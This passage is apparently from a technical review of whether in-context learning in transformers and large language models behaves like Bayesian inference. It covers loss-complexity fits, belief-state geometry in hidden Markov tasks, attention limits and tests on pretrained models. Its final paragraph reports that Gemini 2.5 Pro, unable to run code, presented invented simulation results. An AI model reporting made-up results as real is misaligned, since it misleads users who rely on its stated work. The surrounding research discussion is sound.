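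Using only two candidates also makes the fit easier. The account applies only after an initial period of training, because at first no average of M and G resembles the network's forecasts. Wurgaft and colleagues use a rule of thumb to set the end of this period. They expect that adding candidates would be straightforward for Markov chains, where there are four. Gibson and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, because slowing one layer moved a threshold without changing any candidate's loss or program length. The formula could fit that result only with new values of α, β and γ.

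There is a further gap at the point where the network reads a prompt. In the formula, the weights depend on the training data alone. A full Bayesian learner would keep updating them as the prompt arrives:

$$\frac{w'}{1-w'}=\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{M(\text{prompt})}{G(\text{prompt})}.$$

Suppose training leaves the two predictors with equal weight, and a prompt from a new urn is 20 times as probable under G as under M. Bayes' rule would lower the weight on M from 0.5 to about 0.05, but the formula keeps it at 0.5. Transformers can make this kind of adjustment. Those trained by Panwar and colleagues reweighted two classes of functions within a prompt almost exactly as a Bayesian mixture would.

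The difference matters most for unfamiliar tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. They name unfamiliar sequences as an important next step. The omission is awkward because the ability to solve new tasks is what made the departure from the Bayes-optimal predictor interesting. There is also some evidence that the formula would fail on unfamiliar sequences. When Aswadi and colleagues gave a regression network trained on eight vectors a prompt from a new vector, the recovered posterior matched neither predictor. A formula that puts nearly all the weight on memorizing would instead imply a match with M.

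### A tradeoff derived from the training objective

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) uses data compression to derive a tradeoff between loss and complexity, without assuming a simplicity bias. In prequential coding, a predictor compresses a sequence by encoding each token in about as many bits as its log loss on that token, then learning from the token before predicting the next. The total code length is the sum of the next-token losses, so training a transformer on next-token loss minimizes the code length.

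A model's complexity affects the total code length through the extra bits needed while it learns. The add-one rule encodes the 32 coin flips with 5 heads in about 22.7 bits. If the best-fitting bias of 5/32 were known in advance, the flips would take 20.0 bits, so learning the bias adds 2.7. A model with more to learn would add more bits, and one too simple to fit the data would need more bits per flip. To keep the total low, the predictor has to fit the data well and learn from few examples.

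Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training one set of transformers to predict the output for a new input, and another to predict the output for an input already in the prompt. A narrow bottleneck kept the second set from looking up the answer. With few examples, the first set made smaller errors on new inputs in linear regression, in regression on sums of sine waves, and in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. With many examples, the difference disappeared. In a polynomial regression with 15 examples, the second set fitted unnecessary high-order terms to the noise.

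Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as reaching a conclusion similar to their own, but the two tradeoffs involve different kinds of complexity. Elmoznino and colleagues consider the complexity of the model that a network infers from one prompt, such as the bias of a coin, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues need the complexity of the prediction rule stored in the weights, including any table of training tasks. The next-token loss does not penalize the size of that table. The memorizing predictor has the shorter code on sequences from the training urns however large its table is, so the objective favors it. Elmoznino and colleagues' result therefore explains why a network should avoid overfitting a prompt, but not why it would generalize beyond its training tasks.

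Their experiments also show that the objective alone does not determine how well a network does. With many Mastermind examples, a small network trained from scratch on each game did better than the transformers that learned in context. Their suggested explanation is that a transformer can't do enough computation in a single pass to use all the examples. The best architecture depended on the task. A standard transformer was the only one to do well on Mastermind, but two architectures without attention did better than it on sequences from hidden Markov models.

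### Whether suitable assumptions can always be found

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. They tentatively conclude that it is approximately Bayesian given a simplicity bias and evidence that accumulates with diminishing returns.

The triviality objection applies here too, because some set of assumptions will make almost any behavior Bayesian. Elmoznino and colleagues apply it to the prior that a network has before training. Nobody specifies that prior, so a researcher can explain either success or failure at generalizing to new tasks by saying that the prior had the right or wrong structure. They call such explanations just-so stories. To explain the results of Raventós and colleagues, they suggest that the transformer lacked the capacity to store so many tasks and learned a simpler,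 broader prior instead. But they do not calculate how much capacity would have been enough, so much the same objection applies to their suggestion.

The objection only partly applies to Wurgaft and colleagues, because they specify a prior that rules out some results. If extra tasks lengthen the memorizing program and shrink its loss advantage, the predicted time to memorization cannot fall as tasks are added, for any positive β and γ and any α below 1. Networks that memorized 512 urns sooner than 64 would have refuted the formula. The objection is stronger where the assumptions came after the data, as with the factor of five and the separate β for each width. It does not apply to the early leveling off, which they accepted as a failure.

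Under this account, a network that memorizes, one that generalizes and one in between would all count as Bayesian, with different values of α, β and γ. The label is therefore less informative than the values, which describe how quickly a network learns and how strongly it resists complex solutions. Researchers currently obtain these values by fitting them to trained networks. They could improve on this by using the trend in β to predict where the boundary lies for a width that nobody has trained yet, and then training networks of that width to check.

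## How attention limits belief updating inside the network

Some researchers start from how a transformer computes, which Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not describe. They take a task whose exact Bayesian solution proceeds one token at a time, work out what an attention layer could compute instead, and look for that computation inside a trained network.

### Belief states in a hidden Markov model

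A coin's bias stays fixed for a whole sequence, but a hidden Markov model's state keeps changing as the model emits tokens. The belief state is the posterior over the current hidden state given the tokens so far.

The usual test case is a process called Mess3, with hidden states A, B and C and tokens 0, 1 and 2. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. It then emits the token that matches its new state (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) with probability α, or one of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2 each. Let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting token z. If η is the belief state written as a row of three probabilities, and **1** is a column of ones, Bayes' rule gives the next belief state as

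$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1}.$$

Suppose x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Before any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. A first 0 raises the probability of A to 0.6. The state may then move, which lowers that probability to 0.48, and a second 0 raises it to 0.735. After another possible move, a third 0 brings it to 0.788. Each update depends on the result of the previous one.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty in one state. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal when plotted for all possible sequences. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a four-layer transformer trained only to predict the next token. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream.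 The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

Mess3 is a lenient test, though. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mess3's belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. A linear probe therefore cannot show whether a network represents the belief state or only the next-token probabilities.

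Shai and colleagues' other process, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) better than they matched distances between forecasts (0.31). But this match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. They did not test how the network updates its beliefs.

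### Independent corrections in place of recursion

A first-layer attention head cannot carry out the recursion. At each position it computes one weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. Each of these vectors depends on the token and its position, but not on the belief state when that token arrived.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, wrote down a version of belief updating that fits this limit. It starts from π, the belief before any tokens, and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one observed:

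$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big].$$

Here S_d is the hidden state at position d and z_s is the token at position s. In Mess3, each step of the hidden process multiplies the information a token gives about the current state by 1 − 3x. At x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so the current token's correction has weight 1, the previous token's 0.55 and the one before that 0.30. A single 0 shifts the probability of A by 0.267, and three in a row shift it by 0.267 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.30), or 0.494.

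| Tokens so far | Probability of A, Bayes | Value for A, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained version overshoots because it doesn't account for earlier tokens having already made A likely. It also misses interactions between tokens. It gives state C the same value, 0.086, after 0 0 0 and after 0 0 1, because a 0 and a 1 count equally against C. Under Bayes' rule, C has probability 0.106 after 0 0 0 and 0.154 after 0 0 1, where the evidence for A and B conflicts.

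These differences hardly affect the loss. If a network used the constrained values to predict the token after 0 0 0, its expected loss would be only about 0.0002 bits above the Bayesian predictor's. The Bayes gap would barely distinguish the two procedures, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

### What the activations matched

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer for each pair of x and α on sequences of up to ten tokens. They compared the residual stream after attention with the residual stream after the feed-forward layer.

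At the second point, the activations formed the Bayesian fractal, as in Shai and colleagues' network. After attention, they formed a different fractal, which Bayes' rule does not predict but the constrained equation predicts closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6. The feed-forward layer then stretches and compresses this constrained shape into the Bayesian one.

The constrained equation also predicts that the head's attention to an earlier token should fall by the factor 1 − 3x with each further position, whatever the tokens are. The vectors that the head adds should point in three directions, one per token, toward the corners of the triangle. Where the head gives a token unusually high attention, that token's vector should be correspondingly short. The trained networks had all these properties, but at the first two positions the token embeddings pointed the opposite way from what the theory implies,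 and Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why.

Values of x above 1/3 provide a stronger test because they make 1 − 3x negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so a 0 is evidence for A now and against A one step later. The weights become 1, −0.5 and 0.25. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should be unable to produce this pattern. Two heads could produce it if one handled the positive terms and the other used vectors pointing in the opposite direction for the negative terms. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Networks with two heads recovered the right geometry, and their heads split the positive and negative terms as predicted.

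### How much the architecture explains

This is a better example of a derived deviation than the fits in the previous section, because the decay rate comes from x, which the experimenter sets before training, and no parameter is adjusted to match it. The one-head and two-head models differ only in architecture, and the Bayes-optimal predictor is the same for both.

However, the derivation assumes that attention carries out the constrained update, and Piotrowski and colleagues made this assumption after noticing the decay in trained networks. The assumption is natural, but they did not prove that this update gives the lowest loss available to a one-layer network or explain why training finds it. A head could instead add log probabilities, for example, and leave the feed-forward layer to convert them back. The predictions about the vectors and the second head are better evidence for the assumption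 than the decay rate, which prompted it.

The account mostly explains what happens inside the network. The feed-forward layer removes most of the deviation before the network makes its forecast, so the Bayesian ideal still describes the output well. The exception is the network with one head and x above 1/3, which forecasts worse because of its architecture. The theory predicts that this network will do worse, but not by how much.

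The range of α in which the equation works is informative too. At α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information, and near that value the constrained equation is a first-order approximation to Bayes' rule. Further away the two separate. With x = 0.15, the values for A after three 0s are:

| α | Bayes | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.462 | 0.457 |
| 0.6 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 0.85 | 0.959 | 1.290 |

The last figure cannot be a probability. Activations don't have to be probabilities, so a network could still represent it, but it would be a poor starting point for the feed-forward layer. This may be why the measured geometry deviates from the equation as α moves outside the range 0.2 to 0.6.

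The equation fails for RRXOR. No single earlier bit carries any information about the current hidden state, because the pattern lies entirely in combinations of bits. Every correction except the current token's is therefore zero, and the equation forecasts a 50% chance of either value for every bit. Shai and colleagues' four-layer network still learned the RRXOR belief states, so it must have combined tokens in some other way. In the published version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues say that later layers in deeper networks refine the first layer's constrained representation. That account describes Mess3, but it cannot explain how a network solves RRXOR, because the first step would leave nothing to refine.

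### When one head is enough

*Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families* (ICML 2026) proves that a single attention head can compute some posteriors exactly. The result requires a latent variable with finitely many values and observations from an exponential family, a class that includes coin flips and Gaussian noise. The proof relies on the fact that a head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, which is also how Bayes' rule turns log prior plus log likelihood into posterior probabilities.

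Suppose, for example, that a coin's probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the network has already counted 2 heads and 3 tails. An attention head can score each candidate θ as 2 log θ + 3 log(1 − θ), which is a dot product of the counts with stored numbers. Exponentiating and normalizing the scores gives the exact posterior weights, 0.8 for θ = 0.2 and 0.2 for θ = 0.8. If the vectors being averaged are the values of θ, the attention head outputs 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads.

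The same work proves that a single head can represent only log-linear posteriors, whose log odds are a weighted sum of the observed quantities. If the scores must also measure similarity the same way for all observations, a single head can be exact only when the noise is Gaussian-like. Other kinds of noise require several heads, each approximating part of the range. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a similar exact result for assigning a point to one of two Gaussian clusters with the same shape.

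Mess3 lies outside the log-linear class for most values of x. After the tokens 1 0, the odds of state B over state C are 1.85. Adding another 0 in front lowers them to 1.77, although a 0 on its own provides no evidence about B versus C. A weighted sum of separate token contributions cannot produce that change. At x = 0 the state never changes, so each token multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and counting tokens is enough to compute them. At x = 1/3 the process picks a new state at random every time, so only the latest token matters and the constrained equation is exact. The conflict between recursion and attention therefore depends on the data as well as the network, and arises when past tokens matter but the state keeps changing.

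Some limits come from how standard attention normalizes its weights, which is easy to change. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a task in which one token carries the signal. Because the weights must sum to one, a head still outputs noise when no token is relevant to it, so the network cannot represent the Bayes-optimal estimator. Changing attention so that a head can output almost nothing removes this limit.

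### When more layers are enough

More layers can also handle the recursion, because the belief update is a product of matrices. To multiply eight matrices, a network can multiply neighboring pairs, then pairs of the results, and finish in three rounds instead of seven successive multiplications. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) proved in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that a transformer with L layers can fit any hidden Markov model on sequences of up to 2ᴸ tokens. Four layers are therefore enough for ten tokens, and Shai and colleagues' network had four.

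The opposite limit holds when depth is fixed and sequences keep growing. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) argues that models of bounded depth cannot approximate many hidden Markov models. It notes one exception, a table that lists the answer for every possible input. Mess3 has only 59,049 sequences of ten tokens, so a one-layer network with an enormous feed-forward layer could in principle use such a table. The networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, with 256 feed-forward units, are too small to do this, so their deviation comes from attention combined with limited width and depth.

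Having enough layers does not ensure that training reaches the ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer networks on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in reading out the Bayesian beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power of training time. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error eventually rose and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network passed close to the Bayesian representation before settling on a nearby one that it can realize exactly. The evidence is a single run, and a simple model of this process matched the shape of the error curve but not its values.

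Hu and colleagues' experiments distinguish how much depth a transformer needs from how hard it is to train. When old tokens quickly lost their relevance, a fixed number of layers was enough for every sequence length tested. When the whole history mattered, the required depth grew roughly with the logarithm of the length. But transformers of every depth tested failed to learn some tasks, even on short sequences, while recurrent networks learned them. In these tasks, tokens that give information about the hidden state are rare and come after long stretches of uninformative ones.

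Feeding the transformer's output back in as input every few tokens during training restores some recursion. This reduced the errors but slowed training. Transformers also learned to infer belief states in all the models where Hu and colleagues supplied the true beliefs as training targets, much as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* did in its hidden Markov task. The failures on next-token prediction may therefore come more from how little the next token reveals about the hidden state than from limits on what attention can compute.

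## Tests on pretrained language models

Hu and colleagues could supply true belief states because they built the hidden Markov models themselves. Nobody can write down the distribution of a large language model's training text, so nobody can compute its Bayes-optimal predictor. An experimenter who shows a model 50 coin flips must therefore choose a Bayesian reference, usually the rule for a uniform prior over biases. That choice may be wrong for text, since written coin flips probably include many flips of fair coins and many sequences that people made up. A model that predicted its training text perfectly could still be far from the uniform-prior rule, so its distance from a chosen reference is not strictly a Bayes gap.

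### A property that holds for every prior

One way around this difficulty is to test something that all exchangeable Bayesian predictors share. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, the condition described earlier that a model's forecasts should not drift on average during its own rollouts. After n flips, this means that for every k,

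$$P(x_{n+k}=\text{heads}\mid x_{1:n})=P(x_{n+1}=\text{heads}\mid x_{1:n}),$$

where the left side averages over everything the model might generate in between. Exchangeability implies this equation, because swapping flips n + 1 and n + k cannot change their probabilities. The reverse does not hold, so a model that passes might still violate exchangeability.

Falck and colleagues told each model that the flips were independent and came from one coin of unknown bias. Each model read 20, 50 or 100 flips and generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data. They then compared the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations. They also checked whether each generated flip was as strongly correlated with the next flip as with one several steps later. To allow for sampling noise, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior and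 counted a violation when a model's result fell outside that predictor's 95% interval. In one setting, replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1,11), which strongly favors one side of the coin, moved the interval by only about 0.0001, so the test hardly depends on the choice of prior.

Most models passed on short continuations. The main exception was GPT-4, with coins of bias 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more common on long continuations. When Llama 2 and Mistral, which have 7 billion weights each, read 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, their flips drifted steadily toward one side.

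The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, and a single error influences every later flip. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that any approximate method would eventually fail, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers.

Two other tasks gave clearer failures. In one, the models read 100 numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and every model except GPT-3.5 violated the martingale property. The prompt stated the variance, but the numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of only 0.71. Uncertainty about the mean can only add to the variance of a Bayesian forecast, so no prior over the mean can produce a variance below 1. In the other task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted whether patients with or without a fever had a fictional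 disease, and both failed.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks with more data, using the spread of estimates across continuations. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian predictor. They conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian.

One follow-up experiment controlled part of the training distribution by fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin flips with uniformly drawn biases. The model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

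### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon and colleagues, who judge a model by its loss and not by its consistency, calculate how much of that loss comes from order sensitivity. Suppose the Bayesian forecast b ignores order, and the model forecasts q_g when it reads the examples in order g. Let q̄ be the average of its forecasts over all orders. For any outcome y,

$$\log\frac{b(y)}{q_g(y)}=\log\frac{b(y)}{\bar q(y)}+\log\frac{\bar q(y)}{q_g(y)}.$$

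Averaging over outcomes, with probabilities b, and then over orders gives

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\log q_g(y)\big]}_{\text{cost of using one order}}.$$

The last term is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This is the log-loss counterpart of Wakayama and Suzuki's result that averaging over orders never raises squared loss.

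For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.5, and the model forecasts 0.45 when it reads the flips in one order and 0.65 in the other. Its excess loss is 0.0072 bits in the first order and 0.0680 in the second, or 0.0376 on average. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.55, which has an excess loss of 0.0072 bits. The remaining 0.0304 bits, about four fifths of the total, come from reading the flips in only one order.

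Chlon and colleagues tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on sequences of coin flips and of four symbols. Their reference uses a Beta(½,½) prior for coins and its equivalent for four symbols. After 256 examples, the distances from the Bayesian forecast were:

| Task | Model | One order (bits) | Averaged over orders (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 7B | 0.020 | 0.002 |
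| Coin | 14B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Four symbols | 7B | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four symbols | 14B | 0.022 | 0.005 |

Judging from the two columns, order seems to account for roughly 80% to 90% of the distance. This split is rough because the right-hand column comes from a separate comparison that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

These figures describe slightly corrected forecasts. Chlon and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the allowed symbols, which made up more than 99.9% of the total, and mixed them with a uniform forecast that received 1% of the weight. For a coin, no probability can then fall below 0.005. The mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the expected loss, but it can remove much more, because it limits the penalty for a confident mistake to about 7.6 bits. The results could therefore hide rare but serious errors in the original forecasts.

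### Whether 0.02 bits is small

The 7B model's distance of 0.020 bits from the Bayesian predictor is large compared with what is left to learn after 256 flips, though small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip. After n flips, a Bayesian predictor's regret relative to a predictor that knows the bias is roughly 0.72/n bits, or 0.003 bits at 256 flips. Adding the 7B model's 0.020 bits gives 0.023 bits, which is the Bayesian predictor's regret after about 32 flips. By this measure, the 7B model after 256 flips predicts about as well as a Bayesian predictor after 32, and the 14B model about as well as one after 50.

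The results at 256 examples are also weak evidence on whether the forecasts are Bayesian, because by then a simple frequency estimate gives nearly the same answer. The two differ more on shorter prompts. After one example of the four-symbol task, the 7B model was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian reference forecast than to the raw frequencies, and after four examples it was 0.76 bits closer. Most of this difference comes from the weakness of raw frequencies noted earlier. When the reference was compared with the add-one rule, which is itself Bayesian, the difference was at most 0.017 bits, and the model was not always closer to the reference.

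A regression task provides a somewhat better rival, the ordinary least-squares fit, which treats its estimated line as certain. After four examples, the 7B model's forecast was 1.43 bits from the least-squares forecast and 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast, which is still not close. Any vague forecast would tend to be closer to the Bayesian forecast, since it is the wider of the two. Still, the model was more uncertain in roughly the right places, with a correlation of 0.57 between its variance and the Bayesian variance.

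The order effects come from positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers with and without it. Reordering the flips changed the forecasts of the models with positional encoding but not of those without it, whose design otherwise ignored order. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at every example cut the variation between orders about 21-fold, but predictions became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636.

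On practical tasks, the effect of prompt order on log loss varies. Averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.3%. When the prompt contained retrieved passages in arbitrary order, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Wrong priors or faulty updates

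If a model starts from a poor prior but updates correctly, its errors should fade as examples accumulate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most of the deviations they found to poor priors. They asked several open models for the result of a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and all the models favored heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. These models usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Example flips helped more. Three improved the forecasts considerably, although 100 still did not remove the error.

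Their own fits suggest that the models update incorrectly. They gave each model 50 flips from a coin with bias 0.75, then 50 from a coin with bias 0.25, and compared its forecasts with a Bayesian rule that gradually forgets. Before each new flip, the rule multiplies the counts of heads and tails, including the counts that represent the prior, by a factor γ. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which has γ = 1, did not fit; the best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

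Llama 3.1 8B has a discount factor of γ = 0.88, so all past flips together never count for more than about eight undiscounted flips. After 50 flips, the original prior retains less than 0.2% of its weight, so it can't cause later errors. OLMoE has γ = 0.33, so the latest flip makes up two thirds of the evidence. A memory of one or two flips is a large departure from Bayes' rule, although Gupta and colleagues describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a slight discount.

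A prior that allows the coin to change could justify giving somewhat less weight to earlier flips, and in this experiment the coin did change. A test on sequences from a single coin would help distinguish reasonable inference about a possible change from a fixed bias toward recent tokens.

### What a free prior can absorb

A freely chosen prior can account for a preference for heads and, as the Beta(23,1) example showed, for any single forecast. But as long as the flips are exchangeable, it can't explain why reordering them changes the forecast, or why a model's own continuations drift. GPT-3.5's uncertainty about coins is also hard to reconcile with one prior. It was too small after few flips, which would require a strong prior near the true bias, and too large after many. Falck and colleagues point out that such a prior would have kept the uncertainty small.

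These limits don't apply if the prior isn't exchangeable. A prior over coins whose bias changes can produce forgetting, and a prior over sequences that people made up might produce drift. Such explanations are weak unless someone measures how often these sequences occur in the training text. The tests are evidence against the claim that the models are Bayesian about the problem stated in the prompt, but they can't show whether the same forecasts are close to optimal for the training text.

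### Overconfidence in larger models

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. In a running conversation, each model received 100 flips, one per turn, from a coin with bias 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 1. If the remaining errors were ordinary approximation errors, larger models should instead have come steadily closer to the Bayesian forecast.

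An overconfident forecast can have a higher loss than one that ignores the data. When the correct forecast is 0.75, a forecast of 0.95 has an excess loss of 0.32 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for a forecast of 0.5.

The wording of the question may explain part of this result. The model had to predict the next flip and answer only A or B. For a coin that usually lands heads, the best single guess is always heads, so a model that reliably gives the best guess would put nearly all its probability on that answer and look overconfident, even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the question format.

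Results on a second task were similarly split. The models read 50 movie ratings from an unknown user, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another movie. The table gives the total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | User type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
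| Llama 3, 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user but worse at matching the Bayesian forecast of the rating. An ideal predictor uses its identification of the user to forecast the rating, so the two should improve together. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt gave only each user type's average rating for each movie, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings. But every model had this same disadvantage, so it does not by itself explain why the rating forecasts got worse with size.

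### How much evidence stands behind a forecast

Tests on newer models show why a single forecast can conceal this sort of error. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how far a forecast moves when new evidence arrives. They gave a model n old flips with a share π of heads, added m new flips with a share κ, and fitted the new forecast as

$$\text{forecast}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

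The weight w is the number of new flips that the old evidence is worth. For a Bayesian predictor whose Beta prior is worth w₀ flips, a is n/(w₀ + n + m) and S is m/(w₀ + n + m), so w equals n. The prior cancels out, so a miscalibrated Beta prior can't explain a wrong weight.

They presented the old evidence either as a full record of the flips or as a summary of the counts. Both contain the same information about the coin, so 64 flips should have a weight of 64 either way. Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the record was worth 20 to 53 flips and the summary 9 to 151. The results also depended on whether the question asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss:

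| Model | Record, 100 tosses | Summary, 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights were no closer to 64 in larger models. A prior that allows the coin to change discounts old flips, so it could explain weights below 64 but not weights above 100.

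Suppose the old evidence is 32 heads in 64 flips, and 12 of the next 16 flips are heads. The uniform-prior rule raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.549. A predictor that treats the old flips as only 20 raises it to 0.605, and one that treats them as 151 raises it to 0.524. All three forecast 0.5 before the new flips, so comparing them then would have shown no difference. Even afterward, the predictor that underweights the old flips by a factor of three has an excess loss of only about 0.009 bits on the next flip.

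These systematic errors are better evidence of what explains the behavior than a small average loss is, because many rules that roughly track the share of heads achieve a small loss on coin flips. The errors narrow down which rule a model follows and predict how it will respond to new evidence. Average loss remains the better measure for someone who only needs good forecasts on similar prompts.

The weights are also relevant to whether models compute a posterior, which would represent how much evidence supports the forecast. Chlon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B uses internal information about the counts. Transferring a small part of the model's activity from one sequence to another closed 85% to 88% of the gap between the sequences in its preference between the two outcomes. That experiment tested the current forecast but not how much it resists new flips. Li and colleagues copied the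 activity at the end of a 64-flip record into a shorter record in Qwen3.8-27B. The weight stayed at about 2 flips, compared with 21 for the long record. They propose that models keep no running total of the evidence and estimate it again from the text each time they answer.

### Writing out the calculation

This proposal implies that writing the counts down should help. When three of the Qwen models reasoned in text before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. The 64 flips then had a weight of 58 to 67, for both records and summaries. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

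Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record. Li and colleagues could see only these models' replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before replying, so the good results may come from a written calculation too.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) avoided the problem of the unknown prior by writing a prompt that describes eight fictional classes of protein, the prior probability of each, and the exact probabilities of the results of six experiments. The model chooses experiments and updates its probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 from 2026, soon diverged from the exact posterior. By the end, they gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage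 points lower than a Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent.

These models set up Bayes' rule explicitly, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. Their success shows that they can do a Bayesian calculation when the problem is fully specified. It is weaker evidence that next-token training makes their immediate forecasts Bayesian, since the same models failed when they had to answer immediately.

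In a harder version, the probabilities of the results had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response correctly called for a simulation, but the model had no way to run one, so it reported invented simulation results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.
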